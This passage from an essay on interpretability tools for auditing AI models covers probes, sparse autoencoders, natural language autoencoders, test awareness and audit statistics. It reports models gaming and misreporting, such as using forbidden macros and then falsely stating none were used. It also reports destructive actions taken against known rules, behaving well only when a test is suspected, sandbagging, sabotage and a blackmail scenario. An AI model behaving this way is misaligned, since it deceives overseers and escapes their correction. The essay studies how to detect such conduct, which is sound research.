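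In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on one of Google's open Gemma models. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including some with jailbreaks attached, and tested the probes on other datasets with new jailbreaks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful question in capital letters.

The plain probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where autoencoder probes were supposed to have an advantage. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Plain probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, so the autoencoder apparently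 discarded information the task needed.

The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it didn't call them useless. The researchers had used them to discover that the harmful and harmless examples differed in trivial ways, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that simple methods could find such problems too, and that adding autoencoders to a set of ordinary probes didn't consistently improve results.

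Results from 2026 have mostly added to the doubts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, even though they reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that common quality scores are often similar whether the autoencoder is applied to a trained network or a random one.

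Probes still can't replace exploration, because someone has to decide what a probe should detect and collect examples of it. Nobody could have done that for the "toxic persona" before suspecting it existed. Sparse autoencoders are most useful for suggesting where to look. Probes take less compute and usually seem better for detecting something specific.

### Turning activations into sentences

Since nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, a list of features can surprise an auditor, but somebody still has to work out what each feature means. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it, a natural language autoencoder puts ordinary English in place of the list. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. It uses two further copies of the model under study:

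1. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives one activation (here, the full list of numbers at one layer for one token) and writes a few short passages describing it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

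The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations have an average squared distance of 1 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.3, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. Untrained copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4. The full training raised the FVE to 0.6–0.8.

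The method has already helped to explain some odd behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. One such question mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". It seemed to keep treating the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers suspected that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

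In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on its own answer. Deception came up in them only at the point where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of the model's features supported the first part of this account.

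### Checking a translation nobody can read

An accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

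The researchers also tested whether the descriptions correspond to something that affects the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme this with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. The new line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is decent causal evidence, although some of the lines made little sense.

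The descriptions also contain invented details. One description for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Another, for a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. The researchers therefore looked for themes and repeated claims when reading the descriptions.

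Anyone can catch an invented quotation by reading the text, but the text doesn't show whether the model was thinking about deceiving a user. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it can add a plausible thought that the activation doesn't contain. If it makes up details about the text, it may well make up details about the model's reasoning.

More training has not reduced the false claims in descriptions of a model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that it rose, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen argues that rewarding a single best reconstruction contributes to the problem. Suppose one description fits an activation of −1 or 1, each equally likely. Another fits 0 with a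 probability of 75%, and −2 or 2 with a probability of 12.5% each. The best single guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so the two descriptions get the same reward despite their different meanings. Chen instead rewards the verbaliser, the model that writes the descriptions, according to the whole range of activations that fit its description. In tests on three families of open models, this slowed the growth of unsupported claims and kept the gains in usefulness.

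Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, with a version that can read several layers and tokens together. Results on all their audit tests improved early in training, but some got worse if training continued, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a better auditing tool.

Activation oracles have a similar weakness, because they answer a researcher's question about an activation and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%. An unprompted description saying that the model thinks its user is Russian is stronger evidence than a yes to the question "Does it think the user is Russian?"

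### Back to the chocolate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave their tool to AI agents playing the Marks game, this time without access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agents found the underlying motive in 12–15% of runs with the tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and read a description that labelled this as a known bias of reward models.

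This partly answers the worry about the search engine, because the tool's training text included none of the fake Oxford documents. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the faulty model, which had already learned some of their content. A description that mentions the Oxford study may therefore come partly from that earlier training and not from the activation. An auditor can still use the description as a lead, but it is much less reliable as evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

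The result also depended on reading the right layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. The researchers knew which layer to use from earlier work, but an auditor of a new model won't have that help. Even with the tool, the agents lost at least 85% of their games.

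### Models that recognise a test

Auditors also have to deal with models that behave well because they have noticed the test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from autumn 2025, describes an attempt to measure this with 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself while nobody was logging its actions. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

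The researchers then looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Ten came from sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. One prompt in a pair might describe the model as undergoing testing and the other as having a conversation. As with persona vectors, subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction v. To suppress the signal, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v at every token:

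new activation = a − s × v

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often, and some also made it misbehave. The misbehaviour rate was zero or 1–5% for most directions, and the highest was 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the model.

The jump from 0% to 8% is the largest of 14 results, so luck probably inflated it somewhat. With 100 scenarios, a rate of 8% also has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without suppression. In a test of research sabotage, suppression raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5's rate stayed at zero under suppression.

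Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations. Suppression may have damaged the model's reasoning, or the directions may have mixed suspicion of a test with ethical concern. In one example the altered model deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual. The researchers also checked an unaltered earlier version of the model. Among its responses that didn't mention a test, natural variation in four of the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. So recognising tests probably made Sonnet 4.5 look better than it was, but accounts for only part of its good behaviour.

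I think this is one of the best uses of interpretability so far, because reading more transcripts couldn't have shown what the model would do if it were less suspicious. Sparse autoencoders weren't essential, though, since the pairs of prompts also worked.

Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in words, can detect a model's unstated suspicion that it is being tested. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. The figures fell when the researchers made test questions more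 realistic, as they should have. But in a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, so the method must miss some cases. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model suspects one.

### What the 2026 system cards add

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic audited Claude Mythos Preview and found that it had cheated on a task during training. The task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. It wrote nothing about its reasons, but according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader.

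Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, makes a similar claim about more serious behaviour. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and internal analysis indicates that it represents these actions as wrong while taking them. If this is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden won't help much, because it already represents them as wrong.

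In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from June, Anthropic reports that the model's outputs mention being tested much more often than those of earlier models, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has seen only modest effects of this test recognition on behaviour so far.

In September, the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, so its stated reason was based on how models had behaved rather than on what researchers had found inside them.

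### Planted faults and clean audits

The success rates from auditing games all come from deliberately planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that brief, narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training could be spread much more widely. Taylor and colleagues add that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

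Planted faults can also be harder to find. Taylor's team trained its models directly to underperform, so they could do it without writing out any reasoning. A model that sandbagged without such training might reason about it in writing, which auditors could read. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most, so a 58% success rate on AuditBench could correspond to a much higher or lower rate on natural faults.

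Suppose we ignore this problem and take the rates at face value. Before an audit, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. If the audit finds a fault with probability d when there is one, and never raises a false alarm, then after a clean audit the chance is:

P(fault | nothing found) = 0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

| Chance of finding a fault (d) | Chance of a fault after a clean audit |
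|---|---|
| 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest group | 8.0% |
| 58%, its best tool across all models | 4.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

With today's success rates, an audit that finds no fault should reassure the developer only a little. Three independent audits, each with a 58% success rate, would all miss a fault only 7% of the time (0.42³). But, as with Nanda's two monitors, repeating an audit doesn't help if every attempt misses the same faults, and none of the internal tools in AuditBench helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. Natural language autoencoders may consistently miss hidden triggers, because a model may be unable to put its trigger into words even if a simpler tool could detect it.

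A developer can make a clean audit result more meaningful by testing the audit on models with the kind of fault the developer fears most. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent examined five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three and cleared the other two. The researchers conclude that their audits would probably catch a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. But they hadn't trained these saboteurs to hide. And with only three saboteurs to find, an audit that caught just 37% of such models would still find all three about 5% of the time.
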